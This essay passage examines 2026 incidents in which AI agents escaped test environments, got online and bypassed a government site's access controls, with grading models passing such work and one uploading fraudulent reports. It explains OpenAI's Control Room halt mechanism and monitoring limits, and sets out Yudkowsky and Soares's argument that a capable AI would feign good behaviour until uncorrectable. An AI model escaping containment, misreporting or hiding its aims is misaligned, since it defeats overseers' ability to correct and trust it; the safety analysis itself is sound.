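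The agent that reached the outside chatbot used a gap in the network filter around its test environment. Monitoring raised an alarm after about 12 minutes, and an employee acknowledged it three minutes later. The run should then have stopped automatically but did not, and staff ended it by hand about two and a half hours after the alarm (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI took 2.5 hours to stop an AI agent that got online*).

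### What a halt within 35 seconds can do

In November OpenAI described a system that would have shortened this last delay. OpenAI says in *Control Room* that it can now halt a model's output within 35 seconds of a decision to stop a research job. The Chinese news site Ifeng explains the mechanism in *OpenAI部署“Control Room”控制系统* (2026). The monitoring system, or a person, marks the job as stopped. When the job next asks the model for output, the computers that run the model check whether the job still has permission, and refuse the request. A halt can take up to 35 seconds because those computers store recent permissions for a short time to save work. If Control Room fails or someone tampers with it, the computers refuse all such requests until it is working again, whereas Equifax's inspection device let traffic through when its certificate expired.

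An agent that starts misbehaving keeps running until people detect the problem, decide to stop the agent, and halt it. In the September incident, it ran for about 12 minutes before the alarm and two and a half hours after it, or 162 minutes in total. An order to stop at the moment of the alarm would have cut the total to less than 13 minutes. Halting the agent instantly as well would have saved only another 35 seconds, whereas detecting it in half the time would have saved another six minutes. In the Medicare case, a halt within 35 seconds would have saved no time, because the agent had finished weeks before anyone looked.

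Detection is therefore usually the harder part. It also takes computing power, and OpenAI puts the share used by its new monitoring at about a fifth, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Even a very accurate monitor produces many false alarms at this scale. One false alarm per million runs would give staff 1,000 cases to check for every billion runs. OpenAI uses AI models for much of the checking, and they also make mistakes. In one case Forlini describes, a model grading an agent's research marked some answers correct even though the agent had bypassed a government website's access controls to get the data. On 6 October another grading model tried to upload fraudulent reports about what it had found.

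Stopping an agent does not correct the model either. In July, OpenAI models escaped from a test environment and broke into Hugging Face and four other services. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the company paused some of its training for two weeks and announced new safeguards. The September agent still got online, and the company paused training a second time (Kahn, *OpenAI pauses training a second time*, 2026). It also said that it would not resume training that model. The July safeguards were thus a partial fix, much like the first patch for Log4j.

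Control Room covers models that run on OpenAI's own research computers. OpenAI says it has other ways to shut down the service it offers customers, but none of these measures affects an open-weight model on someone else's machine. Even where Control Room applies, 35 seconds is a long time for the fastest worms. Early in its outbreak, Slammer would have grown about 17-fold in that time. The AI-driven worm that Guan and colleagues tested spread so slowly that stopping it after 35 seconds would be hardly better than stopping it after an hour.

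### Failures that might leave no time for correction

In all of these incidents people could still stop the agent and change the safeguards, however late. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who work on the dangers of advanced AI at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) that a sufficiently capable AI would not give them that chance. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

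1. Developers train a model instead of designing its parts, so they can't choose its aims precisely or read them from its weights.
2. An AI that was far more capable than people and had different aims would expect them to interfere. It would have a reason to behave well until they no longer could.
3. Developers can run tests only while they are still able to correct the AI. Good results don't show how it will behave once they are not.
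4. The safeguards would therefore have to work on the first real attempt. If they failed, everyone would die, and nobody could use the experience to improve them.

Yudkowsky and Soares use computer security to explain why safeguards that hold in ordinary use may still fail. An honest visitor to a web directory such as phf would almost never enter a newline character, but an attacker looks for such inputs. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a capable AI to search for gaps in its restrictions in the same way. They also compare AI to space probes, which engineers can't physically reach after launch. Being able to send a correction does not always help, because a bad one can destroy the means of sending another. In 1982 NASA lost contact with the Viking 1 lander on Mars when new battery software overwrote the data the lander needed to point its antenna.

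By contrast, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades, as electricity did, because organisations change slowly and are most cautious where mistakes are dangerous. They argue that a model would have to work reliably in minor tasks before anyone trusted it with important ones, and that its failures in the minor tasks would show what needed fixing. They also rely on defences that work whatever the model's aims are, such as giving each program only the access it needs, monitoring it, and keeping a way to cut it off.

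Slammer finished spreading before anyone understood what was happening, which supports Yudkowsky and Soares on speed. It also shows a gap in the argument from slow adoption. Slow adoption limits the power that people give AI, but not what a program can take through an unfixed security flaw. No owner of a database server decided to adopt Slammer, and no Australian official gave OpenAI's agent access to the Medicare portal.

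The record on defences gives more support to Narayanan and Kapoor. The measures that probably made fast worms rarer, such as home routers and firewalls, worked without anyone knowing what the next worm would look like. But several layers of defence protect less than they appear to if they share a weakness, as Equifax's safeguards may have done. A patient attacker needs just one path that all the layers leave open, and the layers' average failure rate is weak evidence of whether such a path exists.

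The two sides would also read the incidents of 2026 differently. Theo Bearman, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, told Common Dreams that the July break-in was "a quintessential warning shot", which implies that there is still time to respond. OpenAI makes a similar case in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). During limited use of a new model inside the company, OpenAI found failures that its earlier tests had missed. It paused access, added tests and monitoring, and then restored limited access. This is the kind of learning that Narayanan and Kapoor expect. Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that the corrections made after July failed in September, and that an AI waiting for the right moment would give no such warning. The agents of 2026 did not behave like that. The one that used the cryptocurrency wallet wrote down its doubts about whether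 it had permission, where OpenAI could later read them. That is some evidence about today's models, but very little about much more capable ones.

We can't tell from past worms whether an AI would develop aims of its own or hide them. Worms had no aims, and Slammer did not change its method when operators blocked port 1434. We also can't tell from them how likely a failure is that nobody could recover from. People repaired the damage after ten well-known worms, from Morris to NotPetya. By the formula given earlier for trials without a failure, ten such cases are compatible with a 26 per cent chance of irreparable damage each time, even if the next case resembles the past ones. The record also could not include a disaster as final as the one Yudkowsky and Soares describe, because nobody would have survived to record it.

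If some failures can't be corrected afterwards, developers need evidence of safety beforehand. OpenAI partly accepts this in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue training the most advanced models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results. Ideally, this documentation would be a full argument from evidence, like those used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls such an argument an aspiration because each more capable model may behave in ways the previous one did not.
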